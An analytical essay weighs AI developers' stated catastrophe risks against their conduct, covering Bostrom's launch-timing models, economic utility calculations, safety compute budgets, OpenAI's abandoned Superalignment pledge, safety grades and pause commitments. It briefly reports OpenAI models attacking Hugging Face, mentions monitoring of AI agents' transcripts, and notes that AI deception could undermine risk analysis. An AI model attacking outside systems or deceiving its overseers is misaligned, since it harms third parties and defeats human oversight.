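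The people who make the judgement also tend to have a financial interest in one answer. Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic, acknowledged that they could bias him, and said he would reconsider as he learned more about the job. He wrote out his views on AI risk before he joined, so readers can check whether they change. Most builders have not done this. His explanation of why he thinks Anthropic makes the world safer relies on imagining a world without it, and he concedes that such thought experiments can mislead.

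## The view that the benefits are worth the risk

A developer with no rivals could put the chance of catastrophe at 25% and still want to build the technology if they thought success would be good enough to justify the risk. The usual reason given is that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, might cure every disease and stop people ageing. Joe Carlsmith rejects this defence, at least for now. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of an AI catastrophe, has made the most detailed case for the defence.

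### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that life without superintelligence isn't safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within some decades. He compares AI development to a dangerous operation, not to Russian roulette as critics often do. The patient has severe heart disease and may die on the operating table, but she will certainly die of the disease if she refuses.

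He then counts years of life. Life expectancy at birth is about 73 worldwide and the median person is a little over 30, so he gives the average person another 40 years without superintelligence. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of dying at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. People who faced that risk every year would live another 1,400 years on average (1 ÷ 0.0007). If launching superintelligence today would kill everyone with probability x, and would otherwise go well, it raises life expectancy as long as

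(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 0.029, so x has to be below about 97%.

The acceptable risk can still be high for a sceptic who rejects the 1,400-year figure. If success raised the average remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33% (1 − 40 ÷ 60). At Dario Amodei's estimate of 25%, the gamble breaks even if success raises the average to 53 years, and at 10% it breaks even at 44. Someone who expects AI to add 15 years to the average life can therefore sincerely believe the risk is 25% and still want the technology built, provided that they care only about expected years of life.

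The calculation leaves out many things that most people care about. It compares launching today only with never launching. It treats a person's thousandth year as worth as much as her next one, excludes people who aren't alive yet, and assumes everyone gets the extra years, although the owners of the technology might not share it. It also treats death as the worst possible result, and some critics have objected that a botched launch could leave people in permanent servitude. Some of the possibilities it leaves out favor launching. Life after a successful launch might be much better as well as longer, and an AI that escaped human control might not kill everyone.

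When a reader described the 97% risk as acceptable, Bostrom replied that this wording risked being "highly misleading". He meant only that launching raises life expectancy up to that level of risk, if the model's assumptions hold. The reader had noticed that the formula gives the same result for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for the certain killing of 97% of people so that the remaining 3% can live for 1,400 years. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of humanity differently from letting technology advance, even if the expected numbers match, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes. That seems right, but it means life expectancy alone can't determine whether a gamble is acceptable.

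### Launching now or later

Besides launching today or never launching, a developer could wait while researchers make the technology safer. In Bostrom's later models, waiting reduces the risk of catastrophe, but some people who might otherwise have lived for centuries die before the launch.

Suppose the risk is 20% today and safety research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But Bostrom's average of 40 remaining years implies that 2.5% of people die each year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of 2 points. The cost and the benefit almost cancel, so the best wait is only about eight months. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best wait for the same rate of safety progress as Bostrom adds one consideration after another:

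| What the model counts | Risk starts at 5% | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Also values the future less, by 3% a year | No wait | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Also makes life after launch twice as good | No wait | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Also gives extra life diminishing value | No wait | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

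Valuing the future less favours a longer wait here, because most of the extra years of life lie centuries away while the danger is immediate. A better life after launch favours a shorter wait. Very slow and very fast safety research both favour an early launch, because waiting achieves little when research is slow, and fast research soon removes most of the risk. With a starting risk of 20% and years of life as the only concern, the best wait is zero if research removes 1% of the risk each year, 2.6 years if it removes half, and under ten months if it removes 99%.

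Even a well-timed launch can be very dangerous. With all the considerations in the table included, a risk that starts at 50% is still 20.6% on the best launch date. It would be 4.2% if researchers could halve the risk every year.

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system, so he thinks a pause is most useful between building superintelligence and releasing it. His motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one of his scenarios, superintelligence is five years away and the risk starts at 20%. Research removes 5% of that risk each year until the system exists, then works at a rate of 70% a year for a few months. The best plan is to wait about nine months after the system is ready. If developers could also build it sooner, the best plan would be to build it immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. The jump from 5% to 70% is Bostrom's guess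 and has never been observed, so a developer who hurried because of it would be relying on a burst of discoveries that might not come.

In Bostrom's model, the best pause would also be much longer if a treatment for ageing arrived without superintelligence. In a scenario where superintelligence is ready today and the risk starts at 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people also discount the future at only 1.5% a year. Critics objected that Bostrom includes such a treatment as a variation on his model but doesn't estimate how likely it is. He agreed that advances in longevity medicine would be a good reason to delay, but said that progress so far has been slow.

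The short waits also depend on a death rate that is too high for this purpose. If 170,000 people die each day, 62 million die each year, about 0.8% of the world's population and less than a third of the 2.5% in the model. A constant 2.5% gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than in the model. As today's population ages, its death rate would rise to perhaps 0.9% after ten years. With that rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait in the 20% example rises from eight months to nearly ten years, by which time the risk would be about 7%. Someone who shares Bostrom's values and expects steady progress in safety research therefore has reason to want a much longer delay than those in his tables.

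Bostrom doesn't advocate any particular policy, partly because he thinks pauses could go badly in practice. A ban might drive the work into secret military programmes or to less careful countries, or it might become permanent. He is more favourable to a leading developer using its lead to take extra precautions, because that pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that such leads are currently only a few months.

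### What extra wealth is worth

People who talk about AI's benefits often mean wealth as well as health. In a 2024 paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones supposed that AI would raise economic growth to 10% a year, several times its usual rate, but carry a one-time chance of killing everyone. He calculated that the largest chance worth taking was about 33% for people with one common type of preferences, and 2% or less for people who are more averse to risk.

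The gap comes from the utility function, the formula economists use to convert a person's consumption into well-being. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, so going from $50,000 a year to $100,000 is worth as much as going from $25,000 to $50,000. With stronger risk aversion, each doubling adds less than the last, and well-being approaches a ceiling.

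The acceptable risk depends heavily on how well-being rises with consumption. As a simplified example, suppose that people now consume 100 times the amount at which life would be barely worth living, and that AI would make them ten times richer. On a logarithmic scale, their well-being would rise from 2 to 3, because 100 is 10² and 1,000 is 10³. If x is the risk of catastrophe, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − x) × 3 > 2, so they should accept any risk below 33%. Now suppose instead that their well-being is 1 − 1 ÷ consumption. It would rise from 0.99 to 0.999, and they should refuse any risk above 0.9%. Even infinite wealth would only raise it to 1, so no increase in wealth could justify a risk of more than 1%.

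Jones explains the second case by saying that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone. People who already live well would gain more from extra years to enjoy what they have. So if AI's growth also brought cures that halved death rates, the tolerable risk would go back up to about 25%, even for the most risk-averse people he considers. From a selfish point of view, it makes no difference whether a person dies of cancer or is killed by AI, so only the total risk matters. The same holds if people value the future as highly as the present.

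An AI developer who mainly expects abundance from the technology needs an unusually strong appetite for risk to justify a 10% chance of extinction, but one who expects it to cure most diseases doesn't. Jones wonders whether entrepreneurs are less risk-averse than other people.

### A planner who accepts almost no risk

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much stricter limit. They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses for all present and future people. In their model, AI that can do every job better than people takes over the important decisions. If its goals match human interests, the economy grows by 30% a year, and if they don't, everyone dies immediately. Without such AI, growth stays at its historical 1.75%.

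Growiec and Prettner's baseline uses a discount rate of 3% a year and a risk aversion of 1.5, where 1 is logarithmic utility. The planner then accepts a risk of at most 0.28%. The limit rises to about 45% with logarithmic utility and falls to about 0.001% with a risk aversion of 2. With 0.7, the planner would accept any risk short of certainty, because the well-being from such rapid growth adds up to infinity. Growiec and Prettner prefer values above 1 because most studies of individuals find them.

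They also consider slower disasters. In the baseline, the planner would accept guaranteed extinction only if it came at least 196 years after the AI took over. If the danger kept rising as people grew richer, the planner would never allow the technology.

Growiec and Prettner then suppose that nobody can stop the development of AI and ask how much consumption people should give up to make it safe. They use logarithmic utility here, which makes people less cautious than in the baseline. Removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction would be worth giving up 87.5% of all consumption every year, forever. Removing even a 1% chance, with a further 1% chance 50 years later, would justify giving up at least 10% of consumption each year, and about 25% with the baseline rates of growth and discounting.

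The 0.28% limit is probably far too low, because it relies on an implausible assumption about how poor someone would have to be before life was no better than death. Working backwards from the published results, today's consumption must be about 47,000 times that level. For someone who spends $47,000 a year, living on a dollar a year would be exactly as good as being dead. This makes present life seem so valuable compared with anything extra wealth could add that almost any gamble with it looks foolish. If the ratio were 100 instead, the same formula would give a limit of about 6%, which is still below the estimates that Amodei and Elon Musk have given.

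### Which premises make building consistent

The table compares the limits with two stated probabilities, 10% (the bottom of Musk's range) and 25% (Amodei's figure from 2025). Each limit is the risk above which building now is worse than never building, so a risk below the limit doesn't show that building now is better than waiting.

| Source | Premises | Highest acceptable risk | If the risk is 10% | If the risk is 25% |
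|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Only years of life for people now alive; success raises them from 40 to 1,400 | 97% | Build | Build |
| Bostrom | The same, but success raises them from 40 to 60 | 33% | Build | Build |
| Jones | 10% growth, logarithmic utility | 33% | Build | Build |
| Jones | 10% growth, stronger risk aversion | 2% or less | Don't build | Don't build |
| Jones | 10% growth, stronger risk aversion, death rates halved | About 25% | Build | About even |
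| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, logarithmic utility | 45% | Build | Build |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth, risk aversion of 1.5 | 0.28% | Don't build | Don't build |

So Amodei and Musk can consistently believe their own risk estimates and favour building AI if they expect it to make people live much longer or are unusually willing to take risks. Amodei's position is easier to justify than the table suggests, because some of his 25% may be for outcomes short of extinction. The calculations don't show which premises a particular executive actually holds. Executives who promise cures may be motivated more by competition or money than by the hope of cures.

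### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom counts only people alive today, but extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing, a point he used to stress more than almost anyone. In *Full speed ahead!*, a reply to Bostrom's new paper, Häggström (2026) recalls Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting the risk to humanity's future by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. That is more than the number of people who die in a year, so on that view, delaying AI for a year would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by even that much.

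Even a much weaker concern for later generations would considerably delay the best launch date. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. If people alive today care only about their own years of life, Bostrom's formula implies that they should launch after about nine years, when the risk is 32% and they can expect to live 774 more years. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those years for later generations, they could wait about 22 years, until the risk was 16%.

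Bostrom replied to critics of this choice that he wouldn't endorse the existing-people view all things considered. He sees it as one part of a more complicated morality and thinks it is useful to work out what each part implies. He also said that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, or even to living people in other countries. That is true, but someone can care less about future people than about her neighbours and still care a great deal whether any exist. The restriction to existing people is in the paper's title but not in its most memorable lines, such as the comparison with surgery.

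Earlier work on the same question also found a gap between selfish interests and humanity's. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but he found that people who care about their own survival should accept still larger risks. He drew the worrying conclusion that spreading safety techniques might not always make humanity safer, because selfish developers could respond by launching systems they would otherwise have held back.

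### Who gains and who bears the risk

The right time to launch also differs among people alive today. Suppose success would add 20 years to everyone's life. Someone with five years left should accept a risk of up to 80% (1 − 5 ÷ 25), while a 20-year-old who can expect another 60 should accept no more than 25% (1 − 60 ÷ 80). Bostrom makes the same point and adds that poor and sick people have less to lose from a gamble than people who are comfortable. Governments that gave priority to the worst off would therefore launch sooner. But everyone would get the same launch date, so young people would have to risk the most years for old people to gain some.

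One possible answer is that someone who reaches 70 or so has had a full life, so society owes the young a chance to get there before it gambles to extend the lives of the old. This would make the wait much longer. Bostrom rejects this answer. He thinks extra years seem unappealing now mainly because of illness and loneliness in old age, which superintelligence could remove. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. That suggests very old people value the time they have left, though it doesn't show that they would want the young to risk their lives for more of it.

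Bostrom considers people's concern for their families but thinks it roughly cancels out, because grandparents might want to delay AI for their grandchildren's sake while the young might want to speed it up for their grandparents'. Häggström objects that people care about much more than the well-being of those now alive. He thinks an average person would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He is also shocked that Bostrom never mentions consent.

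Häggström also points out that the paper sometimes recommends an immediate launch even when the risk is as large as 95%. He is right, but in the simplest version, which counts only years of life, this happens only if safety research makes no progress. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, the best wait is 15.5 years. Once Bostrom discounts the future by 3% a year, the best choice in the case without progress becomes never launching.

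His larger fear is that policymakers will take the paper literally. He counts Amodei among them and thinks the paper could encourage him to press ahead. Another critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely to argue for speed and forget its assumptions. Bostrom called this plausible and said the same had happened to much of his other work. But he said he wasn't good at staying on message, and that trying harder might spoil whatever value his writing had.

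The people most likely to use it also stand to gain far more than everyone else. In the simplified example with logarithmic utility, people who become ten times richer should accept a risk of up to 33%. A founder who becomes a thousand times richer should accept up to 60%, because his well-being rises from 2 to 5, even though he faces the same extinction as everyone else and has the same attitude to risk. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a few political leaders or heads of AI labs, whose careers, they think, suggest an exceptionally low fear of existential risk. A lab head might therefore be right that the gamble is good for him, even though it is bad for most of the people on whose behalf he takes it.

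## How much money, computing power and staff go to safety

If the head of an AI company thinks there is a 10% chance of catastrophe and that safety research can lower it, we would expect the company to devote a large share of its resources to that research. This is true however the company's leaders justify building AI. Some say that others would build it anyway and that their own company will be more careful, but being more careful costs money. Others say the benefits are worth the risk, but they will get those benefits only if the AI doesn't kill everyone. A company can also do more safety research without leaving the race, so its safety budget is a better test of its leaders' beliefs than its decision to keep building.

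### What the companies have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most precise figure, estimating that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Research carried out by AI systems took about 12%. Anthropic added that the share isn't a direct measure of effort, because safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

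The 6% also leaves out the computing used to serve customers. The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. If Anthropic still divided its computing that way in July 2026, safety's share of the total was about 3.6% (6% × 4.1 ÷ 6.8).

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If 3.6% of the 2026 figure went to safety, it would come to about $360 million a quarter, or $1.4 billion a year. This is a rough estimate, because the 3.6% comes from one week in July, which may not be typical.

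Anthropic's total research budget was $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, more than Merck's or Pfizer's, according to a chart in the trade magazine R&D World. Mowshowitz, who read the company's October share filing, puts its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion and its cash at $131 billion. His ten main points from the filing don't include a figure for safety spending. He thinks the company, when addressing investors, plays down its willingness to pay real costs for safety, so the filing may be a poor guide to what it spends on safety.

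OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not disclosed a comparable share. Staff numbers are even harder to find. In a survey for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), companies could give the approximate number of technical staff on each safety team. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta gave no numbers. xAI didn't return the survey, and the reviewers saw no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team. Only Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a number, "10+". Anthropic did say in November that it was moving more than 100 people to safety work.

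### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the industry's best-known promise to devote resources to safety. It set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had already secured to this problem over those four years.

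OpenAI dissolved the team after Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that safety had become a lower priority than products and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation had never come close to 20%. That August Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that the number of OpenAI staff working on the long-term safety of very powerful AI had fallen from about 30 to about 16.

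After five US senators asked whether OpenAI would keep its promise, Sam Altman wrote on X that it was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the company. This was more generous than the original promise in that it was no longer limited to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. But it was much easier to meet, because OpenAI could now count any safety work, such as filters that stop a chatbot from giving harmful answers. OpenAI hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check either version.

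OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had in 2023, so even if it had kept the promise, that amount would have quickly become a smaller share of its total. OpenAI's spending on computing triples every year, according to one estimate (You). At that rate, the promised amount would be about 7% of the total after one year and under 1% after three (20% ÷ 27). These shares would be higher if the pledge also covered chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. A company that wants to commit a lasting share of its resources has to include future resources in its promise.

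In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and introduced new safety monitoring. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, so it takes about a sixth of the total wherever OpenAI uses it (0.2 ÷ 1.2). That is a substantial share, and OpenAI accepted it in the same summer that its models attacked Hugging Face. But the monitoring covers models OpenAI already has, while its 2023 pledge of 20% was for research into controlling much more powerful ones.

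### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, it collected public documents and survey answers about nine companies, and seven outside experts graded each company from A to F in six areas. The experts used a fixed standard instead of comparing companies with one another, and each decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence. A company's overall grade is the average of its six area grades.

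One of the six areas, existential safety, is about preparing for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts considered whether a company has a credible strategy for controlling such AI, how it monitors the models its own staff use, what research it publishes on extreme risks, and how much it helps outside researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI got a D+, Google DeepMind got a D, and the other six companies failed. In the previous edition (Future of Life Institute, 2025), the top three all got a D.

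| Company | Safety staff | Safety's share of computing | Papers on extreme risks, January 2023 to May 2026 | Existential safety grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Not disclosed | About 6% of research computing in one week | 46 | D+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed for research | 28 | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 40 | D | C |
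| Meta | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 9 | F | D+ |
| xAI | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | 0 | F | F |

The number of publications has grown much more slowly than budgets. Anthropic published 7 of these papers in 2023 and 20 in 2025, while its spending on computing grew about fourfold a year. OpenAI's count fell from 12 in 2024 to 9 in 2025. But papers vary greatly in importance, and companies keep some research secret.

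The reviewers found no explicit strategy for existential safety even at the three leading companies, and one reviewer called Anthropic's plan "sensible but entirely inadequate". The Institute also found no quantitative plan, meaning one that limits the chance that control fails, at any of the nine companies. Several of these companies' leaders have given numerical estimates of the danger, but no company has published an estimate of how much its own precautions reduce it, which is the r in the rule p × L × r > C.

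The panel is probably more worried about AI than most experts. One member, David Krueger, initiated the 2023 statement on extinction. But the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it, so it seems fair to grade their companies by a standard that takes it seriously. A bigger weakness is that the Institute must rely mostly on what companies publish and can't check whether it is true. The grades therefore measure openness as well as safety, and they don't measure spending.

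### Safety's share of research and funding worldwide

The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that about 2% of AI research articles published between 2017 and 2022 concerned safety. It defined safety broadly, so the share that dealt with catastrophe was presumably smaller.

Estimates of worldwide spending depend even more on the definition. The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) gives a figure of just over $100 million for 2024 but doesn't explain what it includes. The figure probably leaves out most of what the companies spend on their own safety research. If Anthropic had given safety 6% of its research computing in 2025, that alone would have cost about $250 million.

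The companies also fund outside research, on a much smaller scale. OpenAI has promised $7.5 million to a fund for independent alignment research set up by the UK's AI Security Institute, and Google DeepMind has a fund that distributes $5 million to $15 million a year. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit connected to the company, could give far more than either. It has committed $25 billion to curing disease and "AI resilience", and said in March 2026 that it would invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. If a tenth of that $1 billion went to safety research, it would equal the estimate of worldwide spending on such research in 2024.

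Growiec and Prettner call current spending on AI safety an "alarming underinvestment", and Charles Jones estimates that the United States alone should spend at least about 1% of GDP.

### How much a worried company might spend

*We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) proposes that AI companies commit 25% of their computing power to safety by 205 points on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined score for a model's abilities. GPT-6 Astra, a leading model of 2026, scores 169. The 25% is based on nuclear power, where safety often accounts for at least 20 to 30% of the cost of building a plant. The comparison is loose, but the difference is a reason for AI companies to spend more, since no reactor accident could kill everyone. ptd concedes that 25% is far too little but defends it as a figure that companies might accept.

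Another approach is to calculate how far extra safety research must reduce the risk to be worth its cost. On the estimates above, Anthropic spends about $24 billion a year on computing for research, so moving another tenth of it to safety would cost $2.4 billion. Suppose the company cared only about its shareholders, whose shares might be worth $1.4 trillion. A 10% chance of extinction would give them an expected loss of $140 billion. The move would pay for itself if it cut the risk by 1.7% ($2.4 billion ÷ $140 billion), from 10% to about 9.8%.

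If Anthropic had a one-in-four chance of building the decisive system, and its research helped no one else, that research would have to make Anthropic's system about 7% less dangerous. If the company instead counted everyone alive, the required reduction would be tiny.

These figures leave out the risk of falling behind, which worries the companies more than the money does. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes how a lab could do more safety research without falling behind. In Gan's model, a lab divides its computing among developing more powerful models, safety research and serving customers. If the lab takes the computing for extra safety research from the customers' share, it reaches each new level of capability just as soon as it would have otherwise. In the baseline case, this cuts the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 14%, within one percentage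 point of the best result Gan found when the lab also slowed its work on more powerful models.

The size of that improvement depends on how quickly safety research produces useful knowledge, which Gan has to assume because nobody has measured it. Customers also pay for the research, so a company can't take too much from them. Still, the model undermines the argument that a company in a race can't afford more safety work.

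### Safety work that also improves the product

One reply to the charge of underspending is that much safety work can't be separated from making models better. Training AI with human feedback, which Paul Christiano and others developed partly as safety research, also turned language models into chatbots that people wanted to use. A company may therefore do a lot of safety work that it counts as product development. People worried about catastrophe also have a reason to spend less, since safety research that improves models may speed up the race to build more powerful AI.

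The reply is reasonable as a warning about the figures, but it doesn't justify a small budget if there is a 10% chance of extinction. Customers pay for a model that follows instructions. They have much less reason to pay for research into whether a future model could hide its goals from its developers, so the market won't fund enough of it. Following instructions can even cause harm. One reviewer for the Index pointed to suicides and cyberattacks as cases where alignment is arguably "working 'too well'", because the model goes along with whatever the user wants. Companies can also separate at least some safety work from the rest, as Anthropic did to estimate its 6%.

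### Too few people or ideas

Another reply is that safety research can't make good use of much more money. Few people are good at it, and nobody has a convincing plan for aligning superintelligence. Evan Hubinger has said that his own company lacks one. If the best ideas already have funding, doubling the budget may achieve little. Anthropic has also said that safety research needs less computing power than training, which supports this argument.

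Some evidence points against this. Leike's team wanted computing power that it couldn't get. Anthropic found more than 100 people to move to safety work in a single month, although some of them presumably had to learn it. According to IT之家, the company's system for checking its AI agents' actions flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further inspection, and only the 50 or so most urgent go to a human reviewer. Automated checks may clear most of the others correctly, but people could read many more than 50 without any new scientific ideas.

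Even if the shortage is real, a 10% chance of extinction is a strong reason to train more researchers and to fund research with a small chance of success. Gan finds that committing a fixed share of computing power before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also speeds up capability. If a lab head is right that his safety teams couldn't use a bigger budget, the remaining way to lower the risk is to slow AI development and give the existing researchers more time.

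### Leaving the research to AI

The companies also expect AI systems to do much of the safety research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the company is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. By August 2026 Claude was leading about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. If this continues, a dollar spent on safety in 2027 might buy far more research than one spent in 2026, and it would make sense to wait.

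But AI will also speed up work on making models more powerful. If AI makes every researcher ten times as productive and safety still gets 6% of the computing, safety research will be no better able to keep up than before. Waiting makes sense only if the company will move a large share of its computing to safety once AI can do the work, and what happened to OpenAI's pledge is a reason to doubt such promises. ptd's proposal tries to deal with this by tying the 25% to a measured level of ability, just short of the point where ptd expects AI to match top experts.

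The company would also have to trust the AI that did the research. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic acknowledges in its safety policy that AI systems will do much of the analysis behind its risk assessments, and that their capacity for deception could undermine that analysis. At a 10% risk, this is a reason to spend heavily now on ways to check research done by AI, because people can't rely on the results without them.

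### What the companies could publish

Much of the dispute would be settled if companies reported every quarter, under a fixed definition, what share of their computing goes to safety. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job that runs on their chips, with its purpose, user and model, and publish totals that auditors can check. They warn that a company could cheat a simple version of the system, but think extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if a company tried to cheat. If that means six percentage points, an audit would catch a company that used 5% of its computing for safety and claimed 25%, but might miss one that used 5% and claimed 10%.

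Anthropic has gone further than its rivals. It says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to bring in evaluators from several independent organisations, give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors, and let them monitor figures such as these. Headcounts would be even easier to disclose, since any company could publish them immediately.

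A low share for safety wouldn't prove that a company's leaders disbelieve their warnings, because they might think that more money would achieve little. Better evidence would be a record of which requests for staff and computing power the company's safety teams made, how much they expected each to reduce the risk, and which ones the leaders refused. Fortune's sources described such refusals at OpenAI in 2024, but no company publishes a record like this.

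## Whether developers slow down when they say the danger is high

A worried company can slow down as well as spend more on safety. Companies' responses to proposed slowdowns are a better test of their motives than the fact that they are building AI. All four readings predict that a company will mostly carry on if nobody else stops, but they differ on what it will do if every company has to stop.

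A company that keeps developing AI only because its rivals do should welcome binding rules on every developer, and it should stop if its rivals verifiably stop. A company that doesn't believe in the danger should resist both, since it would expect to lose money for no benefit. A company that wants the benefits of AI soon should accept a short delay that makes its systems much safer, but oppose a long one.

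| Reading | Binding rules on everyone | Rivals verifiably stop | Nobody else stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disbelief | Resists, unless the rules hurt rivals more | Carries on | Carries on |
| Recklessness | Resists if they cost it money | Carries on and takes the lead | Carries on |
| Race | Supports them | Stops | Carries on, unless it can afford to spend some of its lead |
| Benefits worth the risk | Accepts short delays, resists long ones | Slows down for a while | May still delay briefly to make its own system safer |

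### Promises to pause

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project that shared its values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI has since competed hard with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose leaders signed the same statement on the risk of extinction from AI as OpenAI's leaders did.

In September 2023, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy sorted AI models into levels of danger, modelled on the safety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens, and set out the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its models were about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready, regardless of what anyone else did. OpenAI adopted a similar framework that December. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic,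 Google, Meta and xAI, agreed to set limits on severe risks. They undertook "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep it within those limits.

The companies later added conditions that depend on what their rivals do. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, issued in February 2026, no longer included its unilateral promises to pause. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the careful ones could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also warned that some future safeguards may be difficult or impossible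 without collective action, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026), a blog post on the company's finances.

This is the race defence almost word for word. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and some were ahead of it. Anthropic said it had hoped other companies would copy its policy and governments would turn such policies into law, but that governments had moved too slowly. That may be true, but a promise to stop is tested only when there are strong reasons to continue, and Anthropic withdrew this one as its models were approaching the higher danger levels.

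Anthropic retained a narrower promise to delay development if it considered itself the leader of the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, according to Time. By September, Karpf thought Anthropic was winning, and Amodei thought the danger was serious enough to call for a slowdown. But Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter. When the lead changes this quickly, a company can nearly always find reasons to think it isn't far enough ahead to stop.

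### From a proposal to a petition

Anthropic made its best-known conditional commitment to slow or stop in *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, published on 4 June 2026. If systems existed for checking that developers around the world had really stopped, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

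Favaro and Clark asked only for the world to have the option of an industrywide pause, although Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic was urging one. They also wrote "we expect" about the company's behaviour, which is weaker than a promise. But they did say that slowing the technology down to gain time would probably be good if it were possible, and a company that disbelieved the danger would have little reason to volunteer that.

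They gave two reasons for not stopping alone. A slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. One lab could pause immediately, but that would only change who was in front, without starting the wider public deliberation they thought was missing.

In late July, employees of the leading companies made a similar request in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories the day after its release. They wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

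| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These figures come from a count by Andrew Trask, which Mowshowitz quotes. They understate support among researchers because the totals include sales and office staff. The signers include Amodei, OpenAI's Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. Mowshowitz found almost no signers from xAI, although its founder has put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20%.

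Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. Anthropic linked its support to its own research on recursive self-improvement. OpenAI was vaguer about timing, saying that "at some point in the future" AI might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

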